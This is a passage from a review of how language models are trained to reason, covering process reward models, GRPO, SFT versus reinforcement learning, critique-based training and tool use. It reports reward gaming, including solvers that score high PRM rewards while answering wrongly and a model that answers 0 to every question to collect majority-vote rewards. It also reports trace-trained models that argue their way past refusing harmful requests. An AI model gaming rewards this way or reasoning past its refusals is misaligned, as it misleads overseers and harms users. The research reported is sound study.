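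The main comparison was also uneven, because the ORM and the PRM learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment, using the large PRM in place of human annotators. They trained small reward models on the same solutions, labelled in one of three ways: a grade for each step, a single verdict on whether every step was correct, or a check of the final answer. Step grades worked best with every amount of data. The single verdict clearly beat the final-answer check, since it rejects right answers with bad reasoning, such as the 60-pence solution to the pens problem. So part of the PRM's advantage comes from more accurate verdicts, and the rest comes from labels that show where the error is.

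Grading each step lost its advantage over a large number of answer checks when there were only a few step labels. Lightman and colleagues think this is why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference in final answers.

### Step labels without people

Few developers can afford 800,000 human judgements. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe the usual substitute, which is to estimate whether a step is correct by checking whether solutions that continue from it reach the right answer. A method called Math-Shepherd used this approach in 2024.

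To score the first step of the fluent pens answer, "twelve pens are four groups", a model might continue the solution from that point eight times. If six of the eight continuations reach 7.20, the step scores 0.75. If seven of eight succeed after the next step, "four groups cost 8 pounds", that step scores 0.88. The third step, "the discount takes off 20 pence", is wrong, and if only one of eight continuations corrects it, the score drops to 0.13. The PRM then trains on these scores, or on yes-or-no labels based on them. The process takes 24 continuations and an answer checker.

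These labels measure how likely a model is to succeed from a given point, not whether the step is valid. If one success in eight is enough for the label "correct", the faulty discount passes. The 60-pence solution stands at 7.20 after its false first line, so every continuation that stops there counts as a success for that line. A sound first step gets a low score if the model can't complete the method. Estimates from eight continuations are also noisy. If the true chance of success is one half, the measured share is typically off by about 0.18. Alibaba tried to reduce such errors in Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a PRM that appears in several of the experiments below, by filtering automatic labels for consensus.

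### Training the solver on step scores

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes how to train the solver itself with either kind of grade, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO, the method from the first section, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. When only final answers are graded and three of eight are right, every token in a right answer gets a push of +1.29 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.77. In the process version, a PRM gives a reward at the end of each step, so the push can differ within one answer.

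Early results were discouraging. In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (2023), PRM rewards raised accuracy on GSM8K but lowered it on the harder problems of MATH. Much depended on how the researchers combined the step scores. Using the highest step score worked best on GSM8K but left MATH accuracy below the baseline, and averaging the scores failed too. Both methods can give a solver a high score despite a fatal mistake. The fluent pens answer, with step scores of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.10, gets 0.98 if the highest score is used and 0.68 if the scores are averaged, but only 0.095 if they are multiplied.

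Multiplying the step scores favours short solutions. Five steps scored at 0.98 each give 0.90, and twenty give 0.67. Adding the scores favours long solutions. These biases may explain two opposite behaviours that *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports in models trained against reward models. Some models pad their solutions with correct but needless steps, and others write hardly any steps. Answers were no more accurate in either case.

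Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model using only the product of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's step scores as the reward. It solved 31.2% of GSM8K, compared with 71.1% for the same model trained with an answer checker. Its solutions kept a neat, numbered format and earned high PRM scores, but often ended at the wrong answer. The PRM's scores had matched correctness fairly well on MATH500 and much less well on harder problems, where a solver most needs guidance. The damage isn't inevitable, since a 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.0% with the PRM and 92.3% with the answer checker. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports an even wider gap between reward and accuracy on competition problems, where trained models earned PRM rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%.

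Gao and colleagues measured this same over-optimisation in ordinary reward models, and grading each step doesn't prevent it. A PRM is still a trained model, and it can miss some kinds of error, including wrong steps that are fluently written. Problems of this kind were part of why DeepSeek abandoned a PRM when it built R1.

### Step scores that defer to the answer

Several groups responded in 2026 by giving priority to the answer checker. Agrawal and colleagues use step scores only when every attempt at a problem is wrong and the model would otherwise learn nothing from GRPO. Before training, their smaller model failed every attempt at 45.6% of the MATH problems. When some attempts succeed and others fail, they use only the answer checker's grades. The judge in Zhou and colleagues' *Reasoning Arena* has a similar role.

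In the groups where every attempt fails, VeriGate credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. For the fluent pens answer, the sums are 2.05, 1.07 and 0.10. The method then subtracts the average for all steps in the group and divides by the spread, so training tends to reinforce the first step and discourage the discount step. An early step also gets a larger sum simply because more steps follow it. A stock phrase that raised every sum equally would bring no advantage, but one that only some attempts contain still can.

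| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker, GRPO | 71.1% | 39.8% | 15.1% | 24.8% |
| Answer checker, improved GRPO | 71.8% | 44.4% | 15.7% | 26.6% |
| PRM product only | 31.2% | 14.2% | 3.6% | 10.0% |
| PRM product, only when all attempts fail | 71.0% | 39.6% | 25.3% | 26.7% |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.7% | 27.8% |

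Agrawal and colleagues report an improvement of about 20% over GRPO, but this is an average of relative gains and comes mostly from a jump on AMC, a school competition. The average score rose by 3.0 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one. Compared with an improved version of GRPO, which also used only the answer checker, their method scored 1.2 points higher on the smaller model but was behind on MATH500. Most of the benefit over plain PRM training came from restricting when the PRM's scores are used. That change alone raised the average from 10.0% to 26.7%, and a more elaborate way of assigning credit to each step added about one point.

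*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) introduces PROGRS, a method that lets the PRM influence every group of attempts but limits how much it can reward wrong answers. PROGRS adds a process bonus to the training signal from the answer checker. A right answer's bonus is proportional to its PRM score, while a wrong answer's bonus depends on how far its score is above or below the average for the wrong answers in the group.

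In one example from Rezaei Ravari and colleagues, the solver has to find the largest possible value of a fraction with four variables. It assumes that all four are equal and gets 3/4, but the true maximum is about 0.81. The reasoning is orderly, and the PRM gives it 0.736. The other wrong attempts also score well, and their group averages 0.643, so the bonus is based on a difference of only 0.093. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues also argue that subtracting the group average leaves the average update unchanged and only reduces noise. That can't be quite right, because an equal bonus for every wrong answer would make wrong answers more likely, and subtracting the average removes that bonus.

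A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 74.9% on MATH500. Training with the answer checker alone, using twice as many attempts per problem, gave 69.7%. Without the centring, the score was 67.8%, worse than with no PRM. A 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than an answer-only run on MATH500 (81.5% against 77.3%) but lower on AMC (57.0% against 66.0%). Comparing runs by number of attempts leaves out the considerable computation needed to run the PRM on every step.

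Human step labels also gave poor results in this kind of training. Gan and colleagues trained a PRM on a fifth of PRM800K and used it, as in VeriGate, only when all attempts failed. After training, the solver averaged 59.0% on six mathematics tests, compared with 59.2% before training and 63.0% when trained with the answer checker alone. Gan and colleagues suggest that the labelling rule partly explains this result. PRM800K's annotators stopped at the first error, so the PRM had almost no examples of solutions that go wrong and then recover, which modern reasoning models often produce.

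Their own PRM therefore estimates two probabilities for each step: α, that it breaks a valid solution, and β, that it repairs a broken one. The probability that the solution is valid after step t is

p(t) = p(t−1) · (1 − α) + (1 − p(t−1)) · β

Suppose p is 0.95 before the faulty discount, which has α = 0.9 and β = 0.02. After that step, p falls to about 0.10. If the next line is "Wait, the tenth comes off the whole bill", with α = 0.05 and β = 0.8, p rises to about 0.81. A final-answer label can also train this PRM, because the final value of p depends on all the earlier steps.

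The solver averaged 65.4% with this PRM, the best result in the comparison. But its entire lead over answer-only training came from AIME, where it scored 38.9% against 23.3%, and it was slightly behind on the other five tests combined. AIME has few problems, so the benefit needs confirming on a larger set of equally hard ones.

### Steps that a rule can check

Another way to avoid a PRM's blind spots is to grade steps without one. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, rewarded each step of a GSM8K solution if the step's result matched a calculation in the reference solution. A model with half a billion parameters reached 63.7% accuracy this way, compared with 53.8% when rewarded only for the final answer.

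The step-trained model's reasoning was sound in only 22% of 45 test questions, compared with 40% for the answer-trained model, although Palandye and colleagues describe the step-trained model's reasoning as more valid. Its solutions were also about six and a half steps too long. A model can evidently match individual calculations without combining them into sound reasoning. A reward based 90% on the step score and 10% on the final answer gave 61.1% accuracy and sound reasoning in 60% of the questions, although 45 questions are too few for precise comparisons.

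Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, check a wider range of claims. They work mostly on chess, where the model has to find the best move. They first use SFT to teach the model to list candidate moves in a fixed layout, stating what each one captures, how play might continue and how likely it is to win. A program can then extract each claim and compare it with the rules or with the analysis of Stockfish, a chess engine. The reward combines these results with the quality of the final move, and gives more weight to the kinds of claim the model still gets wrong.

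Kim and colleagues also measured consistency. In chess, this means the model picks the move with the best chance of winning according to its own analysis. In GSM8K, it means the final answer matches the conclusion of the reasoning.

| Model and task | Training | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chess | SFT | 21.2% | 96.1% |
| | SFT, then answers only | 53.4% | 72.1% |
| | SFT, then answers and steps | 53.6% | 97.8% |
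| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, chess | SFT | 21.5% | 97.8% |
| | SFT, then answers only | 54.1% | 31.2% |
| | SFT, then answers and steps | 54.5% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | SFT | 44.6% | 82.1% |
| | SFT, then answers only | 76.0% | 62.1% |
| | SFT, then answers and steps | 76.3% | 88.9% |

After answer-only training, the second chess model chose much better moves but contradicted its own analysis in more than two thirds of positions. Adding the step checks restored consistency and barely affected accuracy. On GSM8K, 63.8% of arithmetic claims were correct after SFT, 65.8% after answer-only training and 90.5% with step checks, but the step checks did not produce more right answers.

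The reward included checks of this kind, so the improvement in the corresponding scores isn't surprising. In a more independent test, three language models rated the chess explanations from 1 to 5. At equal accuracy, the models trained with step checks averaged 3.4 and 3.3, compared with 2.6 and 2.3 for answer-only training. The answer-only models in that comparison had never learned the fixed layout, which may account for part of the gap. The method also needs a program that can verify the intermediate claims, as Stockfish does for chess, and few subjects have one.

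### Whether the model uses its written reasoning

A step can be correct yet play no part in how the model reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether answer-only training makes models rely on the reasoning they write, in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained small models that could follow instructions but had no special training in reasoning. Their main results are for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 40 puzzle-like tasks.

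Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer at once. Let p(k) be the probability of the model's eventual answer after the first k tokens of reasoning, and p(T) the probability after all T tokens. Then

CIR = average over k of JS( p(k), p(T) )

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 from before it starts writing until the end, CIR is zero. If the probability stays at 0.1 for the first 60% of the reasoning and then jumps to 0.9, CIR is about 0.22 (with natural logarithms). A jump after 20% gives about 0.07, so a model that finds the answer early and then spends the rest of its text checking it will also score low.

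The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could get the answer from the text. Yu and colleagues delete any statement of the answer and show the reasoning to GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two replies agree and 0 otherwise. The line "12 ÷ 3 × 2 = 8, 8 × 0.9 =" would probably pass, because a reader can finish the calculation without knowing it is about pens. "I will find the price and apply the discount" would fail. The test is lenient, since reasoning can pass with steps missing.

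Answer-only training lowered CIR on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

Yu and colleagues suspected that the models could do many of these tasks without reasoning in words, so they retrained them to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended low, the models that answered immediately were about 5 points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned first were 18 points more accurate. So low scores often mean that the task didn't need written reasoning. This doesn't hurt accuracy, but it matters to anyone who reads the text to find out how the model reached its answer.

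A small amount of SFT before reinforcement learning largely fixed this. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks with scores near zero, had OpenAI's o3-mini write explanations for them, and trained on the reasoning without the final answer. With 64 examples, CIR at the end of training rose from about 0.05 to 0.4, and SR from below 0.1 to about 0.65. Accuracy also rose, from roughly 30% with no examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. This fits Uesato and colleagues' table, where rewarding final answers did little harm to the reasoning of a model that had first learned from worked solutions.

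The other remedy needs no worked solutions. Yu and colleagues added either CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer. Adding either one generally raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. A model could inflate SR by copying the question into its reasoning, but SR still improved when the researchers removed such restatements before the test. When the model started with almost no correct answers, the added reward made its reasoning more specific but did not reliably improve accuracy.

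## Experiments with worked solutions and written corrections

Sixty-four explanations were enough to change how the models in Yu and colleagues' study used their written reasoning. Worked solutions can have this effect because SFT sets a target for every token, including steps the model would almost never write on its own, while a reward can only strengthen what the model has already tried.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, analyse how much a reward can do for a rare strategy. Suppose the strategy appears in a share p of the attempts at a problem, and attempts that use it have a success rate higher by Δ. Its share among the successful attempts is then higher than p by

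p · (1 − p) · Δ / S

where S is the overall success rate. Suppose a model checks its total by a second method in 1% of attempts, and these succeed 90% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest. The check then appears in 2.2% of the successful attempts, so reinforcement learning has something to work with. But with eight attempts per problem, the model would try the check on only about 8% of problems. SFT has the opposite bias, because its largest corrections fall on the steps the model least expects.

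Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) observed this limit in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Llama 2 models on GSM8K, first with SFT and then with several reinforcement learning methods, and concluded that the models hardly explored beyond solutions the SFT model already produced. The best method raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41% to 48%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 96 tries also rose, from 72% to 80%, so the model did explore to some extent.

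Another weakness of imitation is that the student model learns to continue the teacher's steps, but in use it has to continue its own. If each step has an independent 2% chance of departing from anything the teacher would have written, about 64% of 50-step solutions will contain such a departure, and the training data have no examples of how to continue from there. Traces from reasoning models help a little because they include false starts and recoveries, but they show how to recover from the teacher's mistakes rather than the student's.

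### Traces before reinforcement learning

Rahman, Shen and colleagues tested whether imitating traces prepares a model for RLVR under three kinds of weak supervision (*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, 2026). With scarce data, the model practised on as few as eight problems. With noisy rewards, the researchers replaced the correct answer to some problems with the model's most common wrong answer. With proxy rewards, the model earned rewards that didn't depend on known answers, for example by agreeing with the majority of its own 16 attempts.

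The researchers started with existing models and tracked the training reward, the average reward a model earns on its practice problems. They define reward saturation as the first update at which this average reaches 99% of its highest value in the run. Trained on eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B saturated after 302 updates and had gained 29.7 points on MATH500 by then. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct saturated after 55 updates and had gained 10.8 points. Neither model gained more than 1.5 points after saturation.

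Fast saturation looks like memorisation, because Llama's training reward on mathematics rose almost as quickly when most of the answer labels were wrong. Its test scores got worse once half the labels were wrong, whereas the Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% wrong. Majority-vote rewards helped only the Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining. One general Qwen model ended up answering 0 to science questions regardless of their content. In one case it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its answer. It received the full reward because its other attempts had also answered 0.

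This comparison between model families is hard to interpret because only the Llama model had already learned to follow instructions. Some of the Qwen models' larger gain may come from learning to present their answers.

Rahman and colleagues looked for a property that would predict which models generalise. They call a response faithful if its reasoning gives enough support for the final answer and doesn't contradict it, whether or not the answer is right. They used OpenAI's o3 to label responses as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, and labels from two other language models matched fairly well on a small sample. On mathematics, far fewer of Llama's correct answers than Qwen's had faithful reasoning. Llama's attempts were more varied, so a lack of exploration wasn't the problem. On science questions and graph puzzles, faithfulness alone did not separate the models, so the researchers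 had to count how many different faithful approaches each model used.

In the more informative experiment, Rahman and colleagues varied the preparation of a single model, Llama-3.2-3B-Base. They gave one of two copies extra pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then trained both copies with SFT on the same 43,500 problems, using either full reasoning traces or final solutions alone. Each version then went through RLVR with eight problems, with majority-vote rewards, or with 70% of the labels wrong. Meta's instruction-tuned version served as a baseline. The table summarises the gains on mathematics and science tests during RLVR.

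| Preparation | Eight problems | Majority vote | 70% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | None | None | None |
| Final solutions | None | None | None |
| Reasoning traces | Modest | Modest | None |
| Extra pretraining, final solutions | None | None | Modest |
| Extra pretraining, reasoning traces | Largest | Largest | Largest |

So traces were necessary for substantial learning, but when most labels were wrong, they weren't sufficient without the extra pretraining. The final solutions also included working. The published example sets out a calculation in numbered steps, much like a textbook. The successful models had also seen the long, exploratory text that a reasoning model writes before its final solution.

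The models trained on traces also gave more faithful reasoning and took longer to saturate. Rahman and colleagues take this as support for their view that faithfulness leads to generalisation. But training on traces also changes how long the model's answers are and how often it checks them, among other things, so the experiment doesn't isolate faithfulness as the cause. The traces also contained nearly four times as many tokens as the final solutions (about 1 billion against 0.27 billion). The researchers point out that both figures are small next to the 52 billion tokens of extra pretraining, which did little without traces. The amount of text is therefore an unlikely explanation, though a run with equal amounts would have settled the question.

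### Memorising and generalising

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) had led many researchers to a less favourable conclusion about imitation. In one task, a model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model was trained to follow compass directions such as "north" through a city, then tested with relative ones such as "left".

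The prompt stated the new rule each time. With the cards described in text, reinforcement learning raised the success rate under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while SFT lowered it to 3.4%. In the text version of the navigation task, reinforcement learning raised the share of correct steps from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it to 1.3%. The pattern was the same in versions with images. However, Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a model that had already been through SFT, and found that it needed this start to produce answers in a stable format.

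A score of 1.3% is far worse than guessing between a few directions, which suggests the model could still find its way but was answering in the wrong vocabulary. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this explanation with the card game and with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained a Qwen model on the commands up, down, left and right, then told it in the prompt to use other symbols, such as 1 for up. Its success rate fell from 98% to zero. In a fake version of the game, where the prompt asked for the new symbols but the program accepted only the old commands, the model succeeded 93% of the time. It had learned to ignore the instruction about which commands to use, because that instruction never varied during training.

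Lin and colleagues varied the prompts by replacing the four commands with random words in every training example. This raised the Qwen model's success rate with unfamiliar symbols in the card game from zero to between 84% and 92%. Varied prompts did little for harder puzzles, which required reasoning traces.

| Training | Training rule | Picture cards count as 5 | Picture cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
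|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 61% | 23% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| SFT, answers only, varied prompts | 78% | 71% | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| SFT, traces | 95% | 90% | 86% | 80% | 26% |
| SFT, traces, varied prompts | 96% | 93% | 89% | 84% | 29% |
| Reinforcement learning | 93% | 80% | 80% | 69% | 22% |

These results refute the claim that SFT can only memorise. They are weaker evidence that it can replace reinforcement learning, because the traces came from another Qwen model already trained on the same games with reinforcement learning. Some of the reinforcement learning runs also produced poor results, with a Llama model solving only 43% of the ordinary Sokoban puzzles, compared with 99% after SFT on traces. With five cards, however, the Llama model did better after reinforcement learning (37%) than after SFT on traces with varied prompts (23%).

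Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that earlier comparisons gave SFT too little data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning, which used eight attempts per problem, raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem matched it on mathematics but scored lower on the other tasks. Training SFT on as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000, closed most of the gap. Adding about 98,000 solutions with wrong answers closed the rest.

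The best training sets in this study also depended on reinforcement learning. The set that outperformed reinforcement learning took 90% of its solutions from the model trained that way and 10% from a larger Qwen model. Hou and colleagues think a model learns more easily from solutions close to its own style, provided that some variety remains.

Part of the measured gap may reflect answer formatting rather than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test whose questions mostly have ten options, the untrained model scored 9.2%, the reinforcement learning model 45.7%, and a model trained on the larger Qwen model's solutions 1.1%. Guessing would give about 10%, so the model that scored 1.1% probably failed to give its choices in the required form. An average that includes this test therefore partly measures formatting.

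Short training can also make imitation look worse than it is. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematical traces. After one pass through the data, the model was better at mathematics but worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it did better than the base model on both, and on programming and science. Early in training it wrote very long answers that repeatedly explored unproductive paths, and its answers became shorter as its scores recovered. Much longer training at a high learning rate eventually lowered scores in all areas, as one would expect of memorisation.

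The dispute isn't over. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning generalises better than SFT in models that process images, and narrows the gap by filtering the SFT data. But nearly all the rebuttals conclude that, in practice, the choice of examples matters at least as much as the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning.

### What a trace passes on

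Ren and colleagues also compared four datasets, and the results help explain what models learn from traces. The first contained the full traces. The second kept the same problems and final solutions but left out the exploratory text. The third paired these problems with solutions written by people, which were often brief and skipped steps. The fourth replaced ordinary mathematics problems with traces of Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

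| Training of Qwen3-14B-Base | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Mathematics, full traces | 95.1% | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Mathematics, final solutions only | 82.4% | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Mathematics, human-written solutions | 74.8% | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% |
| Countdown, full traces | 91.5% | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% |

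A game with four arithmetic operations contains no geometry, programming or chemistry, so the model must have known the relevant facts already. It could learn a procedure from the game, which was to break the problem up, try something, check it, and go back if it fails. The human-written solutions covered the right subject but made the model worse at everything in the table. They would count as worked solutions by any ordinary definition, so it would be a mistake to treat all such data as one kind of signal.

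The procedure helps only models that have the knowledge it draws on. Countdown traces raised the MATH500 score of InternLM2.5-20B, a weaker model despite its size, by less than one point. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or nothing even from the mathematical traces. It kept writing long answers, apparently copying the form of reasoning without gaining its benefits.

Useful and harmful habits can transfer together. After training on full mathematical traces, Ren and colleagues' models complied with more harmful requests. In 67.3% of their responses to such requests, they rationalized helping, for instance by concluding that the purpose was educational. The figure was 31.0% after training on final solutions and 6.3% before training. The researchers suggest that a model that has learned to persist past obstacles may treat its own refusal as another obstacle.

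Worked solutions that all reach the right answer can still differ greatly in how useful they are for training. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, collected solutions to the same 500,000 or so problems from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and kept only the correct ones. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.5% on five mathematics tests after training on R1's solutions and 50.5% after training on those from gpt-oss. Three Qwen models also scored higher with the gpt-oss solutions, each by about five points. Neither longer training nor more room for long answers closed the gap.

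The models fitted R1's traces more closely than gpt-oss's, with a training loss of 0.2 to 0.3 compared with about 0.6, so a low loss is a poor guide to which traces to use. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker results from R1's traces to their frequent branching into a new idea before following up the last one, a pattern the trained models reproduced. Two further experiments support this explanation. Deleting steps at random made the gpt-oss traces much less useful but hardly affected R1's, which suggests that many of R1's steps were redundant. Discarding the R1 traces that branched most often raised the average score by up to 3.6 points, despite leaving less data.

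A small number of good traces can be enough. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on 2,500 traces repeated eight times scored 61.7% on AIME 2024, while one trained on 20,000 traces seen once scored 48.0%, with the same batch size and number of updates. Li, Cao and colleagues likewise found in *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* that small datasets can teach long reasoning and that the structure of the traces is critical.

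Worked solutions can improve a model even when their answers are wrong. Training on 98,000 such solutions improved Hou and colleagues' model, probably because many of the steps were sound. The solutions can also come from a weaker model. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, trained models on traces from significantly weaker reasoners and recovered close to 94% of the gains from reinforcement learning. Ye and colleagues' larger models also outperformed the small model whose faulty solutions they imitated.

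If a model improves after training on wrong answers or a weaker model's reasoning, it can't be getting its correct mathematics from those examples. In these cases imitation mostly draws out an ability the model gained in pretraining. Imitation may still teach something, since a model without this training might know the facts and yet almost never search, check and backtrack in the right order. The evidence fits the view that a model learns the procedure from reasoning traces and already has the knowledge from pretraining. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, adding mathematical pretraining made the same traces much more effective.

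Kong and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can help a model combine familiar operations in new ways. They trained models on artificial puzzles that transform strings of letters, which let them control which operations the model saw and in which combinations. SFT examples usually show each operation alongside the same others, so a model can copy the whole sequence without learning that its parts can be separated. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for any combination that worked, and the model then solved combinations that neither stage had included. The best results came when SFT covered every operation and reinforcement learning concentrated on new combinations. Natural problems don't divide as neatly into operations, but the finding fits the formula at the start of this section, that a reward can make a strategy more common only after the model has begun to use it.

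### Written feedback

A written correction starts from the model's own attempt, so it applies to the situations that imitation leaves out. It also carries more information than a score and takes less work to write than a full solution. But users want a right answer the first time, without having to write a critique. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, therefore studied critiques that are available during training but not when the model is in use.

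A straightforward way to train a model with written critiques is to let it answer, show it a critique, let it answer again, and reward both attempts. This teaches the model to use critiques, but it often does little to improve the first attempt. Song and colleagues propose two ways to make this training improve the first attempt too.

Their first method, self-distillation, trains the model on its own revised solutions. Suppose the model answers 7.80 to the pens problem and is given the critique that the discount applies to the whole bill. It then uses the critique to write a second solution that ends at 7.20. Training raises the probability of this second solution given the original question, without the first attempt or the critique.

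Ordinary GRPO would compare each revised solution with the average revision. If the critiques are so good that every revision is right, each one equals the average and the model learns nothing. Song and colleagues instead compare revisions with the average first attempt. If right answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and three of eight first attempts were right, that average is 0.375. Each correct revision then gets a training signal of +0.625, and a wrong one would get −0.375. The signal for correct revisions shrinks as first attempts improve. This method worked better than imitating the correct revisions, which ignores the wrong ones.

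This method has a statistical problem because the model wrote the revision with the critique in view and might have been very unlikely to write it without one. The standard correction multiplies each update by the ratio of the revision's probability without the critique to its probability with it. Over a long text, these ratios become extreme. If each of 200 tokens is 5% less likely without the critique, the ratio is about 0.00004. Song and colleagues found that the correction made training unstable, and that dropping it gave better results despite the resulting bias.

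The second method, feedback prediction, trains the model to write the critique. The model sees the question and its own attempt, and SFT raises the probability of each token in the critique that attempt received. Training adds this SFT loss to the usual rewards for the two attempts. The loss treats the attempt as fixed, so the model can't reduce it by writing answers that are easier to criticise.

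Song and colleagues argue that predicting criticism improves the first answer because both tasks share the same internal representations, and because a critique gives the model something to learn from every failure. A reward gives little information when success is rare. A model that succeeds in a share ε of its attempts needs on the order of 1/ε attempts to estimate which way to adjust, or about 1,000 for a task it solves 0.1% of the time. Their proof covers a simplified model that learns from a fixed set of attempts.

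In the experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the learner and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters wrote the critiques. The table shows accuracy on the first attempt, without any critique. The mathematics results come from training on the DeepMath dataset.

| Test | Before training | Rewards, one attempt | Rewards, two attempts with critique | Self-distillation | Feedback prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
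| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

On two of the three puzzles, both methods more than doubled the accuracy achieved by training with rewards alone. On Binary Matrix, showing the critique between two rewarded attempts was almost enough by itself. The gains in mathematics were smaller. Feedback prediction scored 5.8 points higher on MATH500 than the better of the two reward-only runs, and the differences on AIME were less than one problem out of 30. Both methods also improved creative writing, according to language-model judges.

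Self-distillation did clearly worse when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, so the improvement came partly from the content of the critiques, not only from the second attempt. But a much larger model wrote the critiques, and it could have passed on parts of a solution while explaining an error. The baselines don't include SFT on that model's own worked solutions, a comparison that would show how much the critique format adds. People wrote none of the critiques, so the experiment also doesn't show whether comments from hurried or mistaken human raters would help as much.

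## Experiments with tool-use training

In Song and colleagues' experiments, the model received critiques only after finishing an attempt. A tool responds during the attempt, so the model also has to learn when to call it and how to use the result. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used human demonstrations and human preferences to teach a model to browse the web, and measured what each added.

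WebGPT was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that read web pages as text. At each step it issued one command, such as searching, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage, and when it stopped browsing it wrote an answer based on its quotations. GPT-3 hadn't been trained to use these commands, so people used the same browser to answer about 6,000 questions, most of them from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations, and the model was trained to imitate them. Raters then made about 21,500 comparisons between the model's answers, most of which were used to train a reward model.

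Nakano and colleagues used the reward model for reinforcement learning and for best-of-64, the best-of-n method described earlier with 64 answers to choose from. For the largest model, raters preferred answers produced after reinforcement learning to those produced after imitation alone 58% of the time. With best-of-64, the figure was 68%. Combining the two methods was hardly better than using best-of-64 alone.

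So the demonstrations enabled the model to browse, and the preference ratings then improved its answers. Raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to those written by the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the model's score by about 0.13, on a scale where a 68% preference corresponds to a lead of 0.75. If that trend had continued, imitation alone would have needed over 300,000 demonstrations to match the best-of-64 answers.

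These figures measure raters' approval, although the raters could at least check each claim against the quoted passage. Nakano and colleagues warn that this rewards a model for picking references that look convincing. When asked about wishes made after a dream, WebGPT relied on a dubious source and answered that thought alone can make a wish come true.

### How a tool call works

Many of the recent experiments use a code interpreter, which runs programs that the model writes. *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop. The model reasons in words, then writes code between two markers. At the closing marker, generation pauses while an isolated computer runs the code. The output, or the error message if the code fails, goes into the text, and the model continues from there. It can repeat this several times before it answers.

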